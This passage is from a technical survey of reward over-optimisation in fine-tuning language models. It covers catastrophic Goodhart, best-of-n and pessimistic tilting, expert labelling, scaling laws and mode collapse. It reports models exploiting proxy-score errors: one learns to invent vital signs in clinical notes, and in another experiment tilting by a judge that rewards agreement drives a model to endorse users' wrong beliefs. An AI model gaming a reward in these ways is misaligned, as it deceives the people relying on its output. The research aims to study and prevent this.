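As $\lambda$ grows, $1+\chi^2$ approaches 20 and the bound approaches $\sqrt{20 \times 1.25} = 5$. The actual gap also approaches 5, because the model then produces only D. Making D rarer does not lower this limit. If D had a base probability of 0.0005, with the other three outputs in their old proportions, the mean squared error would be a hundred times smaller, at 0.0125, but $1+\chi^2$ could reach 2,000 and the limiting gap would still be 5. D would make up half of the outputs at $\lambda \approx 5.8$ instead of 1.6, so reducing the error on base samples a hundredfold only postpones the failure to a tilt less than four times as strong.

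A small error does protect a weak tilt. At $\lambda = 0$, the covariance of $v$ and $s$ is at least

$$\mathrm{sd}(s)\,\bigl(\mathrm{sd}(s) - \mathrm{sd}(s-v)\bigr),$$

with both standard deviations taken over base samples. The first small increase in $\lambda$ must therefore help if the error varies less than the score does. With the rarer D the error's standard deviation is only 0.11, so this condition holds easily. It is sufficient but not necessary: in the original example the error varies more than the score (1.09 compared with 0.89), yet a weak tilt still helps.

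KL divergence does not control the gap in the same way. For example, a new model might give 1% of its probability to an output that the base produces once in a million draws. Its KL divergence from the base is only 0.08, but $1+\chi^2$ is about 101. If the score is 100 points too high on that output and exact on all others, the root mean squared error on base samples is 0.1, while the new model's average score is 1 point too high.

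### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Their first theorem shows that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base arbitrarily close to zero.

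The proof raises the total probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$ and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of $t$ unchanged. These scores all exceed $t$, so they add at least about $c$ to the average. The KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr_{p_0}(s>t)}.$$

When the base model's scores have a heavy tail, the logarithm of the inverse probability of exceeding $t$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence needed for a given gain in average score shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. For example, suppose the base model exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t \ge 1$. A model that exceeds one million once in 100,000 draws, and otherwise behaves like the base, scores about 15 points higher on average at a divergence of 0.0003.

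Kwa and colleagues show that the average of a light-tailed quantity approaches its base value as the KL divergence goes to zero. If the score's heavy tail comes from errors and the true value has a light tail, the average score can therefore grow without limit while the average true value ends up no higher than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

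The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them. With heavy-tailed scores, the normalising constant $Z(\lambda)$ is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, so no exponential tilt exists and the KL-regularised objective has no maximum. The result of training then depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the score and the divergence both keep growing, which might still raise the true value.

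Selecting outputs that score above a threshold can fail in the same way. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, very high scores almost always come from extreme errors, so the selected outputs are on average no better than base samples.

For light-tailed, independent errors, Kwa and colleagues claim the opposite, that the average true value grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero if the true value has no upper limit. This needs a stronger condition than their definition of a light tail. Suppose the true value and the error have exponential distributions with rates 1 and ½, both of which count as light-tailed. The tilt exists only for $\lambda < ½$, where the average true value is $1/(1-\lambda)$ and never reaches 2. The claim holds if $Z(\lambda)$ is finite at every tilt strength.

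The errors also need to be independent of the true value, because averaging zero at every true value is not enough. In a counterexample from the paper, the true value is standard normal, and the score has normal errors with variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1 but is exact otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that middle range. Kwa and colleagues give their average true value in the limit as 0, but it is 1, because normal errors are much more likely to produce a very high score when the true value is near the top of the range. With either limit, selecting for very high scores fails to produce excellent outputs, even though the score measures those outputs exactly.

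To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked close to normally distributed, and scores for random token sequences were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The divergence would be 13.35, because the Llama model almost never produces that sequence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme scores may exist.

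Bounding the score removes the heavy tail but can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, where clipping the rewards would remove any incentive to consider very large gains or losses.

### Best-of-n and a more cautious tilt

Best-of-$n$ raises an output's probability by at most a factor of $n$, so $1+\chi^2 \le n$, and the gap between its outputs' average score and average true value is at most $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$. In the example, the average true value rises from 0.50 with one draw to 0.79 with three, then falls to 0.48 with eight and −0.27 with sixteen.

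*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-$n$ with any chosen model $q^*$ and measures coverage by $\Gamma(q) = 1+\chi^2(q\,\|\,p_0)$.

For scores and true values between 0 and 1, they prove that if $n$ is large enough relative to $\Gamma(q^*)$, best-of-$n$'s average true value falls short of the rival's by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\Gamma(q^*)\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

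More draws reduce the first term, which covers the risk of missing good outputs, but increase the second, which covers the risk of selecting errors. With the best $n$, the bound is of order $(\Gamma(q^*)\,\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues show that on some problems with good coverage, no choice of $n$ improves on the rate $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For a root mean squared error of 0.001, that rate is 0.01.

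The unavoidable loss is smaller. For any selection method, some problem forces a shortfall of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{\Gamma\varepsilon^2}$, where $\Gamma$ limits the rival's coverage coefficient and is at least 16. To match this rate, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a chi-square penalty and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

(The coefficient $\beta$ here multiplies a different penalty, so $\beta = 1/\lambda$ does not apply.) The maximiser is also a tilt, with weights that rise linearly above a cut-off $c$:

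$$q(y) = p_0(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{s(y)-c}{\beta}\right).$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example, $\beta = 0.75$ gives $c = 0$, so the tilt's weights are proportional to the scores. The average score is 1.80, slightly above the exponential tilt's at $\lambda = 1$. The average true value is 0.80, compared with 0.30 for the exponential tilt, because the linear weights remove A without promoting D as much.

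The proof that this works takes a few lines. The penalised objective at its maximiser $q$ is at least as high as at the rival, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_q[s] \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\bigl(\Gamma(q^*)-\Gamma(q)\bigr).$$

Replacing scores with true values adds at most $\sqrt{\Gamma(q^*)\varepsilon^2}$ for the rival and $\sqrt{\Gamma(q)\varepsilon^2}$ for $q$. The second of these is at most $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Gamma(q) + \varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, and the terms in $\Gamma(q)$ cancel:

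$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[v]-\mathbb{E}_q[v] \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma(q^*)\,\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Gamma(q^*) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

Choosing $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{\Gamma(q^*)}$ makes the right-hand side $2\sqrt{\Gamma(q^*)\varepsilon^2}$, which is within a constant factor of the unavoidable loss. According to Huang and colleagues, a KL-regularised tilt can fail to meet this guarantee no matter what coefficient is used.

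The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm draws a batch of outputs to estimate $c$, then uses rejection sampling to draw from the tilt. The weights never exceed a multiple of $1/\beta$, so the number of draws grows roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$, whereas an exponential tilt can require exponentially many. Drawing more outputs makes the sampling more accurate without strengthening the tilt or weakening the guarantee.

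Pessimism still depends on choosing $\beta$ well. In the example, any $\beta$ of 0.05 or less puts all the probability on D. The best $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\Gamma(q^*)$, which a developer usually doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, relative to a single answer from the language model Phi-3-Mini.

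| Reward model | Pessimistic selection | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| GEMMA-RM | +5.6 | +4.1 |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.0 | +12.1 |
| ARMO-RM | +12.4 | +13.1 |

The cautious method prevents the loss with the weakest reward model but has no clear advantage with the better ones. The comparison also favours it, because the researchers picked the best $\beta$ for each case but kept $n$ fixed. Huang and colleagues suggest that right-or-wrong tasks leave little room for improvement. For these tasks, the ideal model is the base model restricted to correct answers, which raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen $n$ is already nearly optimal.

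### Labelling the outputs that a tilt would favour

Instead of tilting more cautiously, a developer can correct the score before using it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* asks which outputs experts should label when they can label only a few. The developer draws outputs from a distribution $\rho$, obtains their true values, revises the score $s$ to a new score $r$ and tilts by $r$. If $J$ uses the true value, the loss compared with tilting by $v$ itself is at most

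$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\;\Bigl(\max_{y,\,f}\frac{p_f(y)}{\rho(y)}\Bigr)\;\mathrm{Var}_\rho(v-r),$$

where $p_f$ is the tilt by $f$ and $f$ ranges over the mixtures of $r$ and $v$. The remaining error therefore matters most on outputs that a plausible tilt would favour but $\rho$ rarely produces.

Since $v$ is unknown, the paper considers a class of scores near $s$. For each output, it takes the highest probability that tilting by any score in the class would give, then normalises these values to form the envelope distribution. No other choice of $\rho$ has a smaller worst-case ratio. The paper's main class allows corrections to $s$ that have a range of at most $S$ and limited variance under $p_s$, the tilt by $s$.

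In the example at $\lambda = 1$, a class just large enough to include the true value gives an envelope that puts about 25% probability on each output. Eight outputs drawn from this envelope for labeling include D 90% of the time, compared with 34% for eight drawn from the base model. Correcting D's score raises the tilted model's average true value from 0.30 to 1.24.

The paper analyses a harder case with one good output and $K$ bad ones whose scores are too high. If 1,000 bad outputs together make up 1% of base draws, then even after labelling 186,000 base samples, at least a dozen of them remain unlabelled with 95% probability, and a strong enough tilt concentrates on those. Labelling about 20,000 envelope samples covers all 1,000 with the same probability. This assumes that each label corrects the score of only the labelled output, whereas revising the judge may also correct the scores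 of similar outputs.

The guarantee requires both $v$ and $r$ to lie in the chosen class, and the paper acknowledges that developers typically cannot verify this. For long responses, the envelope may differ little from $p_s$, because its formula multiplies the probabilities of all responses much rarer than $e^{-\lambda S}$ by nearly the same factor, and normalisation cancels that factor. Still, the paper finds the reweighting necessary when a score overrates several bad outputs to different degrees, since $p_s$ then concentrates on the most overrated ones.

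In one experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An automated judge rewarded completeness, including documented vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the researchers then trained the small model on the revised judge's scores.

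| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised on base samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope labels prevented the damage but barely improved quality. The "true" ratings came from another language model, not from physicians.

A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user stated a wrong belief and the judge rewarded agreement. The base model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting by the judge at $\lambda = 4$ raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels from base samples, the error rate stayed above 33%, while 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. But the test contained only 116 possible answers, so a developer could have labelled them all with fewer than 256 labels. Choosing where to sample matters more when there are too many possible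 answers to label.

### Random errors in observed rewards

Some training methods avoid a reward model and use feedback that people have already given. Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, fine-tune a model that recommends films or books by giving each recorded interaction the weight $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the user's rating. (They write λ for the quantity that is $1/\lambda$ here.)

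They assume that $\hat r$ equals the true value plus an independent error with mean zero and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's with standard deviation $\sigma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the errors for all $m$ items in the catalogue are then at most

$$e_{\max} = \sigma\sqrt{2\log(2m/\delta)}.$$

Tilting by the observed ratings cannot lower the average observed rating. This average differs from the average true value by at most $e_{\max}$ both before and after tilting, so the average true value can fall by at most $2e_{\max}$.

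This limits the possible loss but does not prove a gain, and the limit can be too loose to be useful. For the 3,706 films in the MovieLens 1M dataset, with $\sigma$ = 0.5 stars and 95% confidence, it permits a loss of 4.9 stars, more than the whole range of a scale from one to five. A second bound, for true values between 0 and $R_{\max}$, takes the tilt strength into account:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[v] \;\le\; R_{\max}\bigl(e^{2\lambda e_{\max}}-1\bigr).$$

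To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 stars in the same case, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.004. In the experiments, recommendations were best at $\lambda$ between about 1 and 2. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very loose and recommend choosing $\lambda$ on validation data.

On MovieLens 1M, exponential weighting improved a standard ranking measure by 12.3% over imitation of past choices, and linear weighting improved it by 10.2%. PPO, which optimised a learned reward model, raised the average score from that model by 15.8% but lowered the ranking measure by 76.8%. The reward model was less accurate than simply predicting each film's average rating. DPO with preferences from the same reward model lowered the ranking measure by 93%, but its reward-model score also fell on this dataset, so over-optimising the reward model cannot fully explain the drops in ranking.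 A model does well on the ranking measure when it recommends an item that the user actually chose and rated highly, which favours methods that stay close to past behaviour.

### Measured over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known measurements of the hump in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy models on its preferences. As the optimised model's KL divergence $K$ from the base grew, the gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt K$ and then declined.

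The earlier Gaussian example explains the square root. If base scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the tilt gains $\lambda\sigma^2$ at a divergence of $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the proxy. It models the true values of responses as independent normal variables, each response being relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. It proves that no method can then gain more than

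$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the others, and the highest of $m$ normal values is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. With $p = 1$, the data limit is $3.8\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000. The paper also constructs datasets and proxies that achieve the same rate up to a constant, and recommends that developers let the KL budget grow like $\log(pM)$.

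The theorem limits the best possible gain but does not explain why the gold reward declines after its peak. In the paper's construction, the proxy is the expected true value given the comparisons, so the average true reward equals the average proxy reward and rises with it. The gold reward can decline only if the proxy has systematic errors.

To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts, with a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$ up to 8,192, and repeated the analysis with exponential tilts of the same pools.

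For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks under best-of-$n$, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. When random label errors reversed about a third of the comparisons, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit explained 94.7–96.3% across the reported cases, lower than the 97–99% in the paper's abstract.

The results clearly show diminishing returns to preference data but are weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variance in the first case and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range of $M$, although statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the larger proxies.

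Finding each peak also required the gold reward, which developers don't have when they choose $n$. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of at most about 8, while $\log M$ reaches 12.6 for the largest dataset. Unless $p$ is small, the pools are therefore too small to test the recommended KL budget for that dataset.

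## Comparison with KL-regularised policy optimisation

KL-regularised policy optimisation trains a model to maximise the objective $J$, whose unique maximiser is the exponential tilt $p_\lambda$ with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Training and tilting therefore give the same distribution in the ideal case. In practice they differ, because training can change an output's probability only by adjusting parameters that all outputs share.

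### Gradient steps on the model's own samples

Let $q$ be the model during training and $\theta$ its parameters. The gradient of $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\left(s(y) - \beta\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)\nabla_\theta\log q(y)\right].$$

The training algorithm draws a batch of outputs from the current model, computes the bracket for each and subtracts the average. It then adjusts the parameters to make outputs with above-average values more likely. This needs neither $Z(\lambda)$ nor samples from the tilt. When $q$ equals the tilt, the bracket equals $\beta\log Z(\lambda)$ for every output, so the gradient is zero.

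If the model has a separate adjustable parameter for each output, the tilt is the only distribution that gives every output positive probability and has a zero gradient. Gradient steps can still be slow to reach it. In the four-output example, the first step changes the log-weights of A, B, C and D in proportion to −0.375, 0.075, 0.188 and 0.113. C gains more than D at first, despite its lower score, because the base model produces C three times as often. If D's base probability were 0.0005, the corresponding value for D would be about 0.001, and 95% of batches of 100 draws would not contain D.

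Real networks have far fewer parameters than possible outputs, so the family of models they can represent may not include the tilt $p_\lambda$. Dymetman shows that maximising $J$ over any restricted family is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\lambda)$ over it. Successful training therefore produces the model in the family that is closest to the tilt in this direction of the KL divergence.

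### The direction of fit

A developer can aim at the same tilt by drawing base samples, weighting them by $e^{\lambda s}$ and training a new model on them by maximum likelihood. This maximises

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{\lambda s(y)}\log q(y)]}{Z(\lambda)} = \mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[\log q(y)],$$

which minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\,\|\,q)$, the divergence in the opposite direction. Both divergences are zero only at the tilt, so the direction makes no difference to the optimum if the family contains the tilt. Otherwise the two methods can settle on very different models.

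Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −5 and 5, and the model can represent only a single normal distribution. Policy optimisation fits the model to one peak. The model then has twice the target's density almost everywhere it produces outputs, so the log-ratio there, and hence the divergence, is about $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Maximum likelihood instead matches the target's mean and variance, which gives a model centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 5.1.

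| Fitted model | KL(model, target) | KL(target, model) | Outputs within 2 units of a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 0.69 | 24.3 | 95% |
| Spread across both | 3.7 | 0.94 | 39% |

The first model produces good outputs but covers only half of the target. The second model covers both peaks but produces most of its outputs where the target has almost no probability.

Missing a peak lowers $J$ by only $\beta\log 2$, which is 0.0007 when $\beta = 0.001$. With a penalty this weak, even a slight gain in average score outweighs the loss. Which peak survives can also be arbitrary. In an experiment in *Latent State Marginalization as a Low-cost Approach for Improving Exploration* (2022), a normally distributed policy captured only one of four good regions, and the random initialisation determined which one. A more flexible policy learned several.

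GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The two directions behaved as in the table when the model was a single normal distribution, but both recovered both peaks when the model had a separate probability for each outcome. They consider large pretrained models flexible enough to resemble the second case. In Dymetman's view, the model family usually cannot represent the target in practice, and lowering $\beta$ then drives training toward ever fewer correct answers. The share of the observed collapse that comes from the direction of fit depends on which view is right for language models.

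When answers are marked right or wrong, Dymetman points out an advantage of reversing the KL divergence: $\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,q)$, where $p_T$ is the base model restricted to correct answers, can be used with standard language models, unlike $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_T)$. In his five-output example, this divergence is 0.07 for the varied model with 93% accuracy and 0.91 for the repetitive one with 98%. The varied model therefore scores better on this measure even under strong tilts, where it does not score better on $J$.

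The distinction between policy optimisation and maximum likelihood also applies to methods for image generators. Han and colleagues place FlowGRPO and FlowDPO in the first group, and DiffusionNFT and training only on preferred images in the second.

A model trained to cover its whole target distribution can still lose old abilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that maximum-likelihood training can forget more than policy optimisation when the pretrained model's distribution already has several peaks, even though one might expect it to forget less because it tries to cover everything in its target. Fitting new examples can pull probability away from an old peak, while policy optimisation can move a newer peak toward high scores and leave the old one unchanged.

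Some developers reverse the divergence inside the objective, penalising $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,q)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this does not turn training into a maximum-likelihood fit. It changes the target to

$$q(y) = p_0(y)\,\frac{\beta}{\Lambda - s(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ exceeds the highest score and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-output example at $\beta=1$, $\Lambda$ is 3.09 and the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.16, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.56. The exponential tilt gives D only 0.29. The weights still increase with the score, so the new distribution dominates the base. Unlike a tilt, however, a model trained with this penalty can also give probability to outputs that the base never produces, if they score higher than everything the base can reach. GX-Chen and colleagues add that GRPO may have estimated this penalty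 by accident when its designers intended the usual one.

### Loss of diversity in the target itself

Even a perfect optimiser can produce a model with little variety, because the target distribution itself may have little. For two outputs whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the tilt multiplies the base odds by $e^{\lambda\Delta}$. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a score difference of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting. If the two outputs are equally likely under the base, the higher-scoring one becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, even though a reader might find both acceptable.

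Equal scores leave the base odds unchanged, so weakening the penalty does nothing for the rarer of two correct answers. When both scores and base probabilities differ, exactly one penalty makes two outputs equally likely:

$$\beta = \frac{s(y_2) - s(y_1)}{\log p_0(y_1) - \log p_0(y_2)}.$$

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, two outputs had scores of 0.75 and 1 and base log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so they should be equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.13$. The trained model behaved as predicted, favouring the more common output at $\beta = 0.15$ and the higher-scoring one at $\beta = 0.10$.

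The conclusion that KL-regularised training collapses by design depends on a standard for diversity that requires every high-scoring output to have high probability. A base model can fail this standard before that training begins. When correct answers have equal scores, the target distribution keeps their relative probabilities from the base model, so it inherits any imbalance between them without making it worse.

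The target alone therefore cannot explain their first language-model experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most of these ended on 1, which the base model already favoured, but the target cannot explain any run that ended on 2. Imperfect optimisation is a likely cause. Among equally rewarded answers, only the KL term pulls the odds back toward the base, and at $\beta = 0.001$ doubling the odds changes the bracketed term in the gradient by just 0.0007. Random variation between batches can easily outweigh that.

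GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the scores so that the target itself is varied. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks the most likely output $z$ among those above a quality threshold and replaces the score of every other output above it with

$$\bar s(y) = s(z) + \beta\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p_0(y)}.$$

The bonus for rarity exactly cancels the difference in base probability, so all outputs above the threshold become equally likely. With a threshold of 2 in the four-output example at $\beta=1$, C and D each have probability 0.31. The method loses any preference for D over C, and it favours rare outputs with mistakenly high scores as much as good ones.

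MARA was added to a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and RLOO is another algorithm of this type. With MARA, the model learned to give both answers about equally often in many runs of the 1-or-2 task. In a second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests and tested it with a reward model not used in training.

| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Word-sequence diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
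|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training reduced semantic diversity but increased the diversity of word sequences, so these results do not show a general collapse in diversity. MARA did not restore semantic diversity. With the usual penalty, its gain in distinct answers is within the noise (each figure has a standard error of about 0.25). With the reversed penalty, the gain is about twice the standard error of the difference.

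In a third experiment, on designing drug molecules, MARA found about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules at a lower quality threshold and 11–12% more at a stricter one. Broader measures of structural variety were similar with and without MARA.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the objective more radically. It argues that maximising the average score creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. The paper divides each output's reward $r(y)$ by $q(y)$, the model's current probability of producing that output. Each update must treat this divisor as fixed. If gradients also passed through it, the total gradient would be zero, because the average of $r(y)/q(y)$ is the sum of all rewards, whatever the model. With the divisor fixed, the gradient is that of $\sum_y r(y)\log q(y)$, so training fits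 a target proportional to the reward by maximum likelihood.

Some training methods have a target that is less varied than the tilt. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a correct answer and teaches the original. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, prove that the optimum tilts the base by how much the sampled demonstrations raise each answer's probability. Common answers tend to resemble the demonstrations, so they can gain probability relative to equally correct but unusual ones. In a test with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, GRPO covered both regions at every positive $\beta$, whereas self-distillation always collapsed to one. On a path-finding task, self-distillation did well on single attempts but gained little from extra attempts, and it failed on altered graphs that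 required less obvious routes.

### How quickly the target can be learned

A separate group of theorems concerns how many comparisons a developer needs to learn an unknown score well enough to tilt by it. A model is judged by how far its $J$ falls below that of the ideal tilt, and the regret is the sum of these shortfalls over $T$ rounds of learning.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a simple procedure. Each round draws one output from the current model and one from the base, asks a rater to choose, and refits a Bradley–Terry score to all comparisons so far. The next model is the base tilted by the fitted score. For true scores between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret is of order

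$$e^{\lambda}\,d\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate scores and $d$ measures how often new comparisons can still be surprising. For a fixed collection of comparisons, an expected shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ needs a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Without a KL penalty, the best possible worst-case rates are of order $\sqrt T$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$.

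The penalty allows faster rates because it makes the loss depend on the square of the error. By the shortfall identity, tilting by an estimate $\hat s$ instead of $s$ costs $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two tilts. For small errors this is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_\lambda}(\hat s - s).$$

Suppose two equally likely outputs have scores 0.1 apart and the estimate reverses them. A developer who always picks the apparent winner loses 0.1. Tilting at $\beta = 1$ loses only 0.005 in $J$, because the correct and mistaken tilts both stay close to even odds. If the gap is 0.01, the losses are 0.01 and 0.00005, so the tilting loss shrinks with the square of the error. Estimation errors shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons, so their squares shrink like $1/n$. Summing $1/t$ over $T$ rounds gives about $\log T$.

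The penalty also removes the need for deliberate exploration. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses optimism, which adds a bonus to uncertain outputs so that the algorithm tries them. Wu and colleagues show that the fitted scores alone are enough, an approach they call greedy sampling. With scores between 0 and 1, no tilt changes an output's probability by more than a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ in either direction, so outputs from the base model or any candidate tilted model remain informative about all the other models. In simulations with six actions and $\lambda = 1$, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods, but its regret grew at a similar rate.

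The constants severely limit what the theorem promises for strong tilts. In the fixed-data case under the Bradley–Terry model, a sufficient number of comparisons is

$$\frac{6\lambda\,e^{2\lambda+1}\,C\,\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is the largest factor by which the data underrepresent any pair of base outputs. With a million candidate scores, $C = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, this is about 20,000 at $\lambda = 1$ and $10^{13}$ at $\lambda = 10$. The weaker tilt can multiply an output's probability by at most 2.7, so the affordable guarantee is for a modest improvement.

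Wu and colleagues prove the same rates when no single score explains the preferences. The target is then the equilibrium of the game between two models, as in Nash learning. At $\lambda = 1$, the number of comparisons shown to be sufficient is about 800 times larger than under the Bradley–Terry model. Both results assume that the candidates include the truth and that the developer can find the best-fitting candidate and sample exactly from the resulting model. They bound the effect of limited data but not errors from gradient training.

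### Learning only which response is best

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that logarithmic regret understates how quickly these methods learn. Kang measures temperature-zero regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted score ranks highest. This regret is zero once the fitted score ranks the best response first, even if the rest of the tilt is still inaccurate.

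For example, suppose two responses have scores that differ by 1, so that a rater prefers the better one 73% of the time. After $n$ comparisons, the chance that the majority favours the wrong response is at most $0.887^n$. This bound falls below 1% at $n = 39$. The estimate of the 73% preference rate improves much more slowly and still has a standard error of more than four percentage points after 100 comparisons. If a developer chooses the majority's favourite after every comparison, the expected number of wrong choices stays below 9 however many comparisons are made, because the terms $0.887^n$ have a finite sum.

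Kang proves a general version. When the comparisons are between base outputs, the expected temperature-zero regret shrinks exponentially in their number, so on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons are enough to keep it at most $\varepsilon$. When the developer updates the model and collects new comparisons in each round, the total regret stays bounded however many rounds there are. Kang first shows that any score with the wrong top response fits the preferences worse by at least a fixed amount. The probability that a random sample fails to show this difference falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The KL penalty keeps the outputs close enough to the base distribution for this argument to apply in every round.

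The theorem depends on a margin condition, which requires the best response under every candidate score to beat all others by at least a fixed amount. If the gap in the two-response example is 0.01 instead of 1, the same bound falls below 1% only after about 370,000 comparisons. Language models can often produce near-copies of the best response with almost the same value, so a uniform margin over all possible responses is unlikely. Kang says the condition should apply to separated candidate responses.

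The margin condition also restricts the candidate scores. If one score can change continuously into another with a different best response, some score along the way has a tie for the best response, which the condition forbids. A linear reward model whose parameters can take any value in a ball around zero therefore fails the condition. Under Kang's assumption that the set of scores is compact, the condition leaves only finitely many best-response rules to tell apart, which makes exponential rates possible.

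Temperature-zero regret also assumes that someone can find the top-ranked response, but the trained model samples from a tilted distribution and may rarely produce that response. Kang's result is therefore more relevant to a developer who uses the fitted score to choose from a short list than to one who deploys the trained model directly.

### Where DPO fits

DPO has the same optimum as fitting a score and then tilting. Wu and colleagues' fixed-data guarantee therefore also applies to DPO if training finds the exact optimum over all tilts by candidate scores. Kang proves that his bounded-regret result extends to an online version of DPO, which collects new pairs from the current model.

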